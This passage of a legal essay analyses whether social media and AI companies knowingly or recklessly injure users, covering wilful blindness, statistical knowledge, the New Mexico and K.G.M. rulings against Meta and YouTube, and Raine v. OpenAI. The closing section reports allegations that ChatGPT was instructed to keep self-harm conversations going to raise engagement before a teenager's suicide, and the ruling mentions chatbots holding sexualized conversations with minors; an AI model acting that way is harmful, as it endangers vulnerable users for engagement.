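A company might try to stay below this standard by never measuring anything. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers this, and the US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB had an American patent on a deep fryer. A Global-Tech subsidiary bought one of the fryers in Hong Kong, where SEB's products had no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying. Its customers sold the copies in the United States.

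SEB had to show that the subsidiary knew it was inducing others to infringe a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness would do, and set out two requirements:

1. The defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The subsidiary met both requirements. But the Court rejected the lower court's looser test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough, because it wanted to keep wilful blindness distinct from recklessness and negligence.

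Willful blindness fits a manager who reads alarming pilot results, thinks the full study will probably confirm them, and cancels it so that nobody finds out. The reason for the cancellation matters, because companies also cancel studies to save money. The doctrine doesn't fit a company that never thinks to study its feed, because that company lacks the required belief. A company that suspects a problem and is slow to investigate may have the belief, but it has taken no deliberate action to avoid knowing.

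*Global-Tech* is a patent case, although the Court took its doctrine of wilful blindness from criminal law. It concerns a fact that already existed, and the *Model Penal Code*'s rule on high probability also requires an existing fact. Before release, any injury to a user is in the future, but once the feed has run for six months, whether it has been injuring people is a question of existing fact. With a small extension of the doctrine, a court could treat a wilfully blind company as knowing the answer, then ask why the company would have expected the injuries to stop when it had changed nothing.

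### A thousand injuries and no particular victim

Suppose the company does the full study and finds that its feed causes a serious psychological injury in 1 of every 10,000 users each year. The feed has 10 million users. The expected number of injuries is

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 a year.

If the injuries occur independently of one another, the actual number will fall between about 938 and 1,062 in 95 years out of 100, and the chance of no injuries at all is less than 1 in 10^430. The company is therefore practically certain that the feed will injure some users. Yet each user's risk is only 0.01% a year, so the company can also be nearly certain that the feed will not injure a given user that year.

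The certainty comes from the number of users. The feed is no more dangerous to any of them as the company grows:

| Users | Expected injuries a year | Chance of at least one injury | Risk to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.01% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% | 0.01% |

If certainty that somebody will be hurt counts as knowledge, a start-up with 1,000 users is at most reckless, while a large competitor running the same code injures people knowingly. If the competitor were split into 1,000 companies with 10,000 users each, none of them would have this knowledge, although the same thousand people would be hurt.

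In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Kenneth Simons, a scholar of tort and criminal law, distinguishes statistical knowledge from individualized knowledge. A company has statistical knowledge when it is confident that its activity will injure some people out of many, while individualized knowledge concerns a particular victim. The developer of a tall building has only statistical knowledge that a worker will be hurt, and if it has taken proper precautions, it isn't even negligent. Simons argues that it is ordinarily much more culpable to go ahead with individualized knowledge, as when a person is equally certain that his next act will injure the man in front of him. The Restatement draws a similar line by limiting substantial certainty to a particular victim or a small localized group.

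If courts treated predicting injuries statistically as knowingly causing them, every large manufacturer would count as knowingly injuring people. Carmakers, ladder makers and swimming pool builders can all predict injuries from their sales figures. American health officials knew that the oral polio vaccine caused paralysis about once in every 2.4 million doses. They kept using it for decades because it prevented far more paralysis than it caused, then switched to an injected vaccine in 2000, after wild polio had disappeared from the Americas. It would be odd to say they knowingly paralysed children in the same sense that a poisoner knowingly harms a victim.

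The objection also has a technical side. The definition of recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, so a carmaker can answer that cars are worth the risk. The definition of knowledge doesn't require the risk to be unjustifiable, so a carmaker that "knows" it will injure people would need another justification, such as the Code's separate defence for choosing the lesser of two evils.

Someone who favours treating measured harm as knowing harm can accept that carmakers know their cars will injure people, and say that knowledge is wrongful only when the harm is unjustified. Carmakers and vaccine makers would then not be doing wrong. Most of the argument would be about whether the extra comments justified a thousand injuries, which a court would have to ask about recklessness anyway.

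A better reply is that a platform, unlike a carmaker, might be able to tell which of its customers will be hurt. Its business depends on predicting what each user will do next, and a model trained on the same logs might be able to identify users who are heading for an injury. If the model flagged 200 users who each had a 95% chance of being hurt, and the company left their feeds unchanged, the company would have something very close to individualized knowledge. Those users would be a small group but not a localized one, since they would be scattered across the country. The strength of this reply depends on whether such predictions are possible and whether the company has made them.

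The arithmetic also depends on the rate of 1 in 10,000 being correct. Suppose the company thinks there is a 70% chance that its study is right and a 30% chance that the feed injures nobody. The chance of at least one injury is then about 70%, whether the feed has 10 million users or a billion. Having more users reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't make the study more likely to be right. A company that sincerely disputes causation can therefore deny even statistical knowledge. A jury may doubt its sincerity, especially if its researchers sounded more confident about causation in internal presentations than its lawyers do in court.

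### What the New Mexico jury decided

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over children's mental health and their sexual exploitation on its platforms. Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the trial in two. A jury in Santa Fe heard the claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection statute, from February 2 to March 24, 2026. In May the judge heard the public nuisance claim himself.

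The state told the jury that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety were at odds with its own research, much of which it had kept secret, according to Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability in N.M. social media*. Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff replied that the state had to prove Meta "intentionally lied about its intentions", and could not, given how much work the company had done on safety. After one day of deliberation the jury found that Meta had wilfully engaged in both unfair or deceptive practices and unconscionable ones. It counted 37,500 violations under each heading and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for every one:

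2 × 37,500 × $5,000 = $375 million.

The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on an average of 208,700 teenage users rather than 37,500. A juror, Linda Payton, told the Associated Press that the number of teenagers was a compromise.

The jury's task was narrower than the same news report suggested when it opened by saying the jury had determined that Meta "knowingly harmed children's mental health". Biedscheid explains in his August 6 ruling, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), that the evidence in the jury phase focused on Meta's platforms, their risks, and whether the company had described them accurately. To count violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico used a platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if informed.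 The 75,000 violations therefore don't measure how many children were injured. A teenager who used Instagram happily, but would have refused had she known the risks, could count towards the total.

"Knowingly" also has an unusually broad meaning in this statute. A deceptive statement must be "knowingly made", but in *Stevenson v. Louis Dreyfus Corp.* (1991) the New Mexico Supreme Court held that this includes a speaker who should have discovered the falsehood with reasonable diligence, a standard close to negligence. The finding of wilfulness, which the state needed for the penalties, is more damaging to Meta. But it concerns how Meta dealt with its users, and does not establish that Meta was practically certain any of them would become depressed.

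### What the judge found that Meta knew

Biedscheid's ruling comes nearer to the claim that Meta learned of harm and carried on. One of its headings states that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement", including in ways harmful to teenagers. The First Judicial District Court relied on internal documents and on testimony about them:

| Date | Source inside Meta | Content |
|---|---|---|
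| 2018 | Report | Called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Tests on Instagram | Teenagers were 26% of the people recommended to users the document called "groomers" |
| May 2020 | Presentation | Teenagers' immature brains make them "very vulnerable"; fewer notifications mean less time spent |
| October 2020 | Employee's chat message | A feature that suggests contacts was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors |
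| August 2022 | Presentation on late-night use | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use |
| June 2023 | Research presentation | The ranking of posts for teenagers is "especially driven by engagement terms" |

Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could have optimized differently by giving more weight to safety and well-being, asking users more often what they valued, or measuring results over longer periods than in its usual short experiments.

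This is strong evidence that people at Meta saw risks. The 2019 test is the closest to the engineer's comparison, because Meta was measuring what its own recommendations did. But neither figure is a count of injuries caused by the software, since a recommendation is not an assault and "behaviour associated with problematic use" is not an illness. The judge also found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the litigation, which makes it harder to say that the company carried on as before.

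The heading leaves it unclear what Meta knew. "Knowingly" might apply only to designing for engagement, which Meta could hardly have done by accident, or also to the harm. The finding beneath the heading doesn't settle this. The judge wrote that Meta implemented features designed to optimize engagement and that these features were and are harmful to teenagers, but he did not write that Meta was certain of the harm when it implemented or kept them.

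The answer should have mattered, because New Mexico's public nuisance statute requires knowledge. It applies to anyone "knowingly creating, performing or maintaining" something that injures public health, safety, morals or welfare without lawful authority. The word "maintaining" suits an argument about a company that leaves a harmful feed running. Biedscheid acknowledged that the statute differs from the common law of nuisance in requiring knowledge and a lack of lawful authority. He then gave reasons for finding that Meta's conduct was unreasonable and without lawful authority, but he didn't discuss "knowingly" before concluding that Meta had created both a statutory and a common law nuisance. He didn't explain whether Meta had to know that it was running the features or that they were injuring people, or how sure it had to be. He also didn't cite the Restatement's comment on continuing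 after learning of an interference, which would have given him a way to answer.

Biedscheid discussed probability because New Mexico courts will order someone to end a nuisance only when harm is already occurring or highly probable. He preferred the state's experts to Meta's on causation, and found that more anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation among teenagers were the "highly probable result" of Meta's methods of optimizing engagement. That finding is about the platforms' effects, not Meta's beliefs. "Highly probable" is also a lower standard than tort law's "substantial certainty", and much of the harm he described was spread across a population.

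The judge also wrote that Meta's platforms are a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways detrimental to teenagers' health and safety. The purpose in that sentence is engagement, which Meta doesn't deny wanting, and the damage to health is part of how the platforms optimize for it. The passage therefore doesn't show that Meta meant to hurt children.

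None of this made much difference to the result, since the common law claim does not require proof of knowledge, but it does limit how other plaintiffs can use the judgment. The court's finding, made after a full trial on a large record of internal documents, supports the claim that Meta was aware of danger, but it offers almost no guidance on when awareness becomes knowledge.

### The fund and the orders

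Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to abate the nuisance, meaning to reduce it and repair its effects, in addition to the jury's $375 million. Of the fund, $420 million is for treating young people, $90 million for screening, and $57 million for prevention, referrals and administration. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but the First Judicial District Court cut it to five years because a longer one would treat harms that do not yet exist. The court also reduced the total because other social media companies shared the blame, and refused to make Meta pay for new clinics. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up. The comparison suits the case because Meta had itself used the analogy of a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close.

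Meta must also change some features for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- It must stop most push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and during school hours in term time.
- It must hide counts of likes unless a parent agrees to show them.
- It must limit use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month in total.
- It must not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to it.
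- It must prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with minors.

The judge was especially impatient with Meta about its chatbots. He wrote that the company had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as instructed. He thought harmful misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Expecting misuse in general still falls short of knowing that a particular conversation will injure a particular child, though a developer that reads its logs may come closer to that knowledge.

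### Why the algorithm stayed as it was

The state also asked for changes to the algorithms themselves, but Biedscheid refused to order any. The First Judicial District Court found the requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". It also found that they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, like putting a factory into receivership to cure its pollution, and that they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 because they would directly alter how Meta displays other people's posts.

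He did not restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, for similar reasons. He added that Meta's competitors use them too and were not part of the case. An order against Meta alone might have damaged the company unreasonably and sent teenagers to other apps. He thought legislatures or regulators should deal with features used across the industry. Notifications and like counts were easier to restrict because they have less to do with which posts a user sees.

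Biedscheid had already held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the claim was about Meta's designs and not other people's posts. He had also found that recommended connections between adults and adolescents create the most significant harm in cases of exploitation. His ban on recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults restricts what the recommendation software may produce, but it only filters the results and leaves the engagement objective unchanged. A court can write "never recommend this account to that person" as a rule and check whether Meta obeys it. A rule for how much a predicted comment should count is much harder to write, and the state apparently didn't manage to write one.

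Meta is therefore free to keep optimizing for engagement in New Mexico, within these limits, even though a judge has found that doing so harms teenagers. If one of those teenagers sues over an injury suffered after August 6, 2026, her lawyers will say that Meta could no longer claim ignorance. Meta can answer that it disputes the finding, and that a ruling against it does not prove that it believes the finding. It can also point out that the judge considered ordering changes to the algorithm and declined, although his reasons were unrelated to whether the algorithm is safe.

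### The appeal

Meta said it would appeal, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). It can ask to postpone payment until a higher court has heard the case, but would owe interest if it lost. Torrez told Good Morning America he expected the appeals to last months or years and would press for early payment. The five-year period for Meta's other obligations began with the August order, but it is paused during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

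Meta could challenge the statutory nuisance finding by pointing to the thin treatment of "knowingly". Winning that argument alone might change little, because the common law finding would remain and the judge treated abatement as the normal remedy for both kinds of nuisance.

The penalty from the jury phase of the child safety case looks less open to challenge than the $25 billion that a different New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October 2026, in a separate case about misleading statements on privacy and other policies. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, report that the jury in that case counted 43 million violations by multiplying the number of misleading statements by their potential audience. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told them that the most vulnerable point was counting violations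 without proof that a particular person saw or relied on a statement. The jury instruction in the child safety case at least limited the count to teenagers whose use of a platform depended on not knowing the risks.

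## The case for recklessness

The documents in New Mexico showed that people inside Meta had received warnings about risks to teenagers, but not that any of them was practically certain that injuries would occur. Recklessness requires only that a person be aware of a substantial risk and take it without a good enough reason, so it fits this evidence better than purpose or knowledge does.

Recklessness also avoids two difficulties with the knowledge standard. A company that doubts its own research can still be aware of a risk, and a carmaker can argue that the risk is worth taking. In *Voisine v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court described reckless harm as the result of a "deliberate decision to endanger another". Critics of engagement systems make much the same accusation against companies that ship a feature despite their researchers' warnings.

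The *Model Penal Code*'s definition has four parts: awareness, a substantial risk, a lack of justification, and a gross departure from law-abiding conduct.

### Awareness

The leading case on the subjective test is *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, said that another inmate had beaten and raped her after federal officials put her in the general population of a men's prison. The Constitution forbids prison officials to be deliberately indifferent to inmates' safety, and the Supreme Court held that deliberate indifference means recklessness as criminal law defines it. To be liable, an official must know of facts that suggest a substantial risk of serious harm and actually conclude that the risk exists. An official who should have noticed the risk but didn't is not liable.

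This test is easier to meet than it sounds. Jurors may infer that an official knew of a risk because it was obvious, and an official who strongly suspects the truth can't escape liability by declining to check. An inmate also doesn't have to show that officials expected an attack on her in particular, since it is enough that everyone in her situation faces the risk. If courts applied the same reasoning to a feed, a teenager could show recklessness without showing that the company had her in mind. Having to show that is a serious obstacle to proving knowing harm. Under the opinion, officials who respond reasonably to a known risk are not liable, even if the harm still happens. Companies make a similar argument when they point to their parental controls and time limits.

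*Safeco v. Burr* (2007) used an objective test for recklessness. Federal law requires an insurer to tell customers when it charges them more because of a credit report. Safeco sent no notices to new customers, because it read the law as covering only increases in an existing rate. The Court held that a "willful" violation of this law includes a reckless one, and that a company is reckless if it runs an unjustifiably high risk that is either known or so obvious that it should be known. Safeco had misread the law, but its reading was not objectively unreasonable, so it had not been reckless, whatever its staff privately believed.

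The objective test can help plaintiffs, because a company can be found reckless even if nobody there noticed an obvious danger. But a company could also use the test to argue that its position on a disputed scientific question was reasonable, whatever its researchers feared in private. That argument would considerably extend *Safeco*, which concerned the reading of a statute. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about false claims for government money, the Court looked instead at what the defendants had actually believed.

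*Counterman v. Colorado* explains why the subjective test may matter more when the government punishes speech. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, who repeatedly blocked him. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court required proof that he was aware others could take them as threats of violence and sent them anyway. It rejected negligence because people who fear punishment for a misunderstanding may hold back lawful speech. It also declined to require purpose or knowledge because requiring either would have made real threats harder to prosecute.

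If a feed's choices or a chatbot's answers count as protected speech, a company could use *Counterman* to argue that the state may not punish it for a danger it merely should have noticed. People might still be able to sue for compensation. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a libel case, the Court allowed a private person to recover compensation without proving recklessness, but required proof for punitive damages that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

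### How large a risk, and for what

A risk can be substantial even when the harm is unlikely. In *People v. Hall* (2000), Nathan Hall, an off-duty ski lift operator, lost control while skiing fast down a slope at Vail, hit another skier and killed him. Two lower courts threw out the manslaughter charge, reasoning that a death was less likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court reinstated it and said that a risk can be substantial when its probability is well below 50%. A jury later convicted Hall of a lesser offence, criminally negligent homicide.

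The *Model Penal Code* sets no minimum percentage for the risk, and even a very large risk can be justified. The Code's commentary gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient. The surgeon knows the risk but is not reckless, because the patient has no safer chance of survival.

Asking whether the risk was justified also helps with the problem that harm becomes more certain as the number of users grows, because the benefits grow too. If each user gets the same benefit and faces the same danger, the balance is the same for a start-up and a large competitor, so growth alone doesn't make the risk less justified.

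A company that is compared with a law-abiding person can point to its competitors. If every app sends notifications at midnight, the company can say that it did nothing unusual. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs then carried a working radio for weather reports, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Industry practice is probably a better defense against recklessness than against negligence, because recklessness requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act.

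### A launch with a safer alternative

Suppose a video app has 50 million sessions a day. Its engineers test a notification model, Variant A, which contacts each user when they are most likely to open the app. For many teenagers, that is after midnight. The test implies that Variant A would increase total sessions by 1% and the number of teenagers using the app after midnight on most school nights by 5%, from 200,000 to 210,000. Variant B is the same model except that it sends teenagers nothing between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. It raises sessions by 0.8% and leaves late-night use unchanged.

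The company's researchers think there is a 40% chance that this habit makes teenagers ill. If it does, they expect 1 in 100 of the additional 10,000 teenagers to need treatment for depression or a sleep disorder within a year. The expected number of cases is

0.4 × 10,000 × 1/100 = 40 a year.

There is about a 40% chance that the researchers are right, in which case there will be around 100 injuries. If they are wrong, there will be none. Nobody at the company could therefore be practically certain of harm, which rules out knowledge. But a 40% chance is easily enough to count as a substantial risk.

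If each session earns 2 cents from advertising, the two variants compare as follows:

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sessions a day | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Extra revenue a year | $3.65 million | $2.92 million |
| Extra teenagers using the app after midnight | 10,000 | 0 |
| Expected cases of illness a year | 40 | 0 |

Variant A earns $91,250 per expected case compared with launching nothing, but only $18,250 per expected case ($730,000 in total) compared with Variant B. A jury is unlikely to do this calculation, but the calculation shows how a safer alternative weakens the justification for a risk even though the risk itself stays the same.

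Whether shipping Variant A is reckless then depends on what the head of product knew and did:

| Before shipping Variant A, the head of product | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Read the researchers' warning and the results for Variant B, and wanted the extra sessions | Reckless |
| Saw the rise in late-night use and assumed it was harmless, without asking the researchers | Negligent |
| Never saw results by age, because the team hadn't separated them | Negligent, if a careful team would have |
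| Asked the researchers, who had good evidence that a school holiday during the test caused the rise | Blameless, even if the evidence later proved wrong |

The choice of test matters most in the two negligent cases. Under *Safeco*'s wording, either could be reckless if the danger was obvious enough. Under *Farmer*, a head of product who never saw the results by age has a good defence, but if she saw the late-night figures and says she saw no danger in them, her defence depends on the jury believing her.

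In the reckless case, the app's general benefits do little to justify Variant A. Teenagers may learn things from its videos and keep in touch with friends, but Variant B would preserve nearly all of that. The company has to justify the additional 100,000 sessions a day, which it could do more easily if those sessions were valuable to the people having them. For example, if the late notifications were replies from a crisis counsellor that Variant B would have held until morning, shipping Variant A could be reasonable despite the 40 expected cases, at least until the engineers found a way to exempt those messages.

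### Conscious disregard in California

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code defines the three kinds of misconduct that can justify punitive damages:

- **Malice** is conduct intended to injure the plaintiff, or despicable conduct carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others".
- **Oppression** is despicable conduct that subjects a person to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of that person's rights.
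- **Fraud** is intentional deceit or concealment of an important fact that the defendant knows, meant to deprive someone of property or legal rights or to cause injury.

In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court held that conscious disregard requires awareness of the "probable dangerous consequences" of one's conduct and a deliberate failure to avoid them. The word "probable" may make this harder to prove than ordinary recklessness. The head of product in the example could say that she put the chance of illness at 40% and so thought it possible but not probable. In 1987 the legislature added requirements that the conduct be despicable and that the proof be clear and convincing.

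*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) applied conscious disregard to product design. A Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the Pinto's driver and severely burned Richard Grimshaw, who was 13. Ford argued that malice required an intention to injure. The California Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from $125 million. Ford's managers knew of the danger from crash tests and could have fixed it cheaply. The court also faulted them for weighing lives and limbs against profits.

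That part of *Grimshaw* is awkward for the theory of recklessness, because whether a risk is justified depends on its costs and benefits, yet jurors may punish a company for writing them down. The two can be partly reconciled. The court objected to Ford leaving in place a known danger of death that it could have removed for a few dollars a car, and any honest comparison of costs and benefits should have led Ford to fix it.

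Section 3294 also requires that an officer, director or managing agent be at fault before a company owes punitive damages. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined a managing agent as someone with enough independent authority that her decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". A manager responsible for eight shops and at least 65 employees qualified.

An engineer who sets one ranking weight on her manager's instructions probably would not qualify as a corporate policymaker, however reckless she was. But seniority is only a rough guide, because a weight is itself a rule the company applies to every user. If an engineer can set the weight without approval, a plaintiff could argue that she makes corporate policy whatever her job title. The company would answer that policy means the general principles its leaders adopt, and that a weight is a technical setting.

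### The trial of K.G.M.

The most direct test of these ideas so far is *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, tried in Los Angeles from late January to March 2026. It was a bellwether trial, which helps lawyers on both sides estimate what thousands of similar cases are worth. The plaintiff was Kaley G.M., aged 20, who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said their design had addicted her and worsened her mental health. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

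Her lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), these included YouTube's "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of passing a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. The goal shows that YouTube wanted people to watch more, but it is weak evidence that anyone there was aware of a danger. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* describes more direct evidence of awareness, internal documents in which executives discussed the addictive effects of their products on children.

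Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified for a day and denied that Meta designs its platforms to maximize the time people spend on them. The defence concentrated on causation, pointing to abuse and family troubles before Kaley's use of social media and to medical records that contained no diagnosis of addiction. Kaley testified that cyberbullying made her feel bad but that being away from social media made her feel worse.

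The jury deliberated for nine days, more than 40 hours in total according to Fortune (2026). On March 25 it found both companies liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from YouTube. The Daily Journal reported that jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the amount and how to divide it. A California civil verdict requires nine of twelve votes.

After finding malice, oppression or fraud, the jurors heard arguments about punishment. Meta's lawyer pointed to the company's safety work and said it had not been trying to harm users. That denial addresses intent, but conscious disregard doesn't require any wish to harm. Google's lawyer pointed to parental controls and "quiet hours", a better reply to a charge of disregard because it concerns how the company responded to the risk. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, called the safety tools "band-aids".

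The jurors took about 40 minutes to award another $3 million, including $2.1 million against Meta. They had heard that Meta's shareholders' equity was about $217 billion, which makes the penalty equivalent to about a dollar for a person with $100,000. But the amount is a poor measure of how blameworthy the jurors thought Meta was. Two of them told reporters that the panel reached the $6 million total by considering what an average person might earn and what Kaley had been through, which is closer to how a jury sets compensation.

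### What the jurors found about design and knowledge

On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, the jurors answered yes when asked whether Meta was "negligent in the design or operation of Instagram" and whether this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They gave the same answers about YouTube on the court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for that company. Because the question joined design and operation with "or", it is unclear from the answers which of them the jurors thought negligent. Chakraborty's *Jury Verdict* wrongly states that the jurors did not find either company negligent in design or operation and held them liable only for failing to warn.

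Other accounts overstate what the jurors decided about knowledge. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports a finding that the companies "knew" their platforms were dangerous or likely to be dangerous for minors. The question was whether each company knew this or should "reasonably have known" it, so a juror who thought Meta had only been careless could also answer yes. The other liability questions also required no proof that anyone was aware of a risk. They concerned whether users would realize the danger, whether the company had failed to warn them, and whether that failure had contributed to the harm.

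In deciding on punitive damages, the jurors did. On a separate *Verdict Form*, they found by clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, without having to say which. Malice and oppression require at least conscious disregard, and fraud requires intentional deception, so the jurors must have found something at least close to recklessness against both companies. They didn't have to find that either company wanted to hurt children or was practically certain that it would. Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* overstates the verdict when it says the jurors found "malice, oppression, and fraud".

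The jurors also had no separate question about an officer, director or managing agent, so their verdict doesn't identify who at Meta or YouTube consciously disregarded the danger. Zuckerberg is an obvious candidate at Meta, since he is an officer and two jurors said his testimony "didn't sit well with us". But that remark doesn't show that they found he was aware of a risk years earlier.

### After the verdict

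Both companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. YouTube's lawyers challenged the finding of conscious disregard, arguing that no evidence supported an inference that YouTube "actually believed its service was harming youth" and disregarded that belief (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). This sets the standard a little too high, because a person, such as a drunk driver, can consciously disregard a danger without believing that it has already hurt someone.

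Kuhl denied the motions on June 9, 2026. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from lawyers on Kaley's side, quotes her as finding substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of minors. The language it quotes about YouTube is weaker. She found substantial evidence suggesting that the company "prioritized its own profits over the safety concerns of its minor users". A company can have bad priorities without anyone in charge being aware of a serious danger, and YouTube may use that distinction on appeal. Substantial evidence is also a lenient standard, met if reasonable jurors could have reached the verdict.

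The companies had also argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment protected them. Kuhl answered that Kaley's harms came from design features "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports. This approach allows the case to continue but narrows the evidence of awareness that should count. A memo warning executives about posts that promote eating disorders should count only if it also connects the danger to features such as autoplay or notifications.

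Meta appealed the verdict in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube is challenging it too (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

A second Los Angeles verdict might have helped to show whether the finding of malice was unusual, but the next case settled before a jury could decide it. The plaintiffs, a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, blamed social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with the 18-year-old on October 30, during jury selection, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, reached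 an agreement three days later. The terms are confidential, and companies settle for many reasons, so the settlements are not evidence of recklessness.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam, aged 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The original complaint alleged that Altman brought forward the release of the GPT-4o model to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). This is a typical accusation of recklessness because it alleges that people in a hurry took a risk they could have examined.

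The Raines amended the complaint in October 2025. A *News Alert* (2025) announcing the amendment said it changed the legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Ostrovsky (2025), writing in TIME, attributed this description to the family's lawyers and noted that the change could increase the damages.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* adds allegations about the instructions OpenAI gave ChatGPT. It says that ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI allegedly told the chatbot to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the complaint says, OpenAI also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care" instead. The Raines allege that OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement. Adam's use rose from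 a few dozen chats a day in January, before the second change, to more than 300 a day by April.

The amended complaint changes less than the announcement suggests. Its seven claims are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, plus unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which lets the family pursue claims Adam could have brought himself. None is a claim for an intentional injury such as battery. The complaint still accuses Altman of a "reckless strategy" of putting a rushed release ahead of the safety of vulnerable users.

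In the amendment, the Raines allege that OpenAI changed the instructions on purpose and that its executives knew the product would endanger minors without safeguards. They don't allege that anyone at OpenAI wanted Adam to die. Deliberately removing a safeguard while aware of the danger is close to what California calls conscious disregard, so the amendment matters most for punitive damages, which California generally doesn't allow for wrongful death but does allow in a survival action. Accusing Altman personally also helps the Raines satisfy the managing-agent rule, because he is an officer.

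In *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death*, Harrison Dupré quotes the lawyers' promise to prove that OpenAI acted "with full knowledge" that its decisions would lead to deaths. This is a more ambitious claim than recklessness, and the evidence in the announcement doesn't establish it. The announcement cites Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Even if this is right, it doesn't show how many of those deaths ChatGPT caused or failed to prevent.

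OpenAI's best defense against a claim of recklessness may be that the changes were justified. A flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to, and by the Raines' own account, OpenAI also instructed ChatGPT in May 2024 not to encourage or enable self-harm. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI had ChatGPT continue such conversations to help users or to keep them using the product, and whether it could have offered support with stronger safeguards. In its November 2025 response to the suit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, blamed misuse of the product, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines' lawyers can reply that repeating a suggestion that isn't working is a poor response to a known risk.

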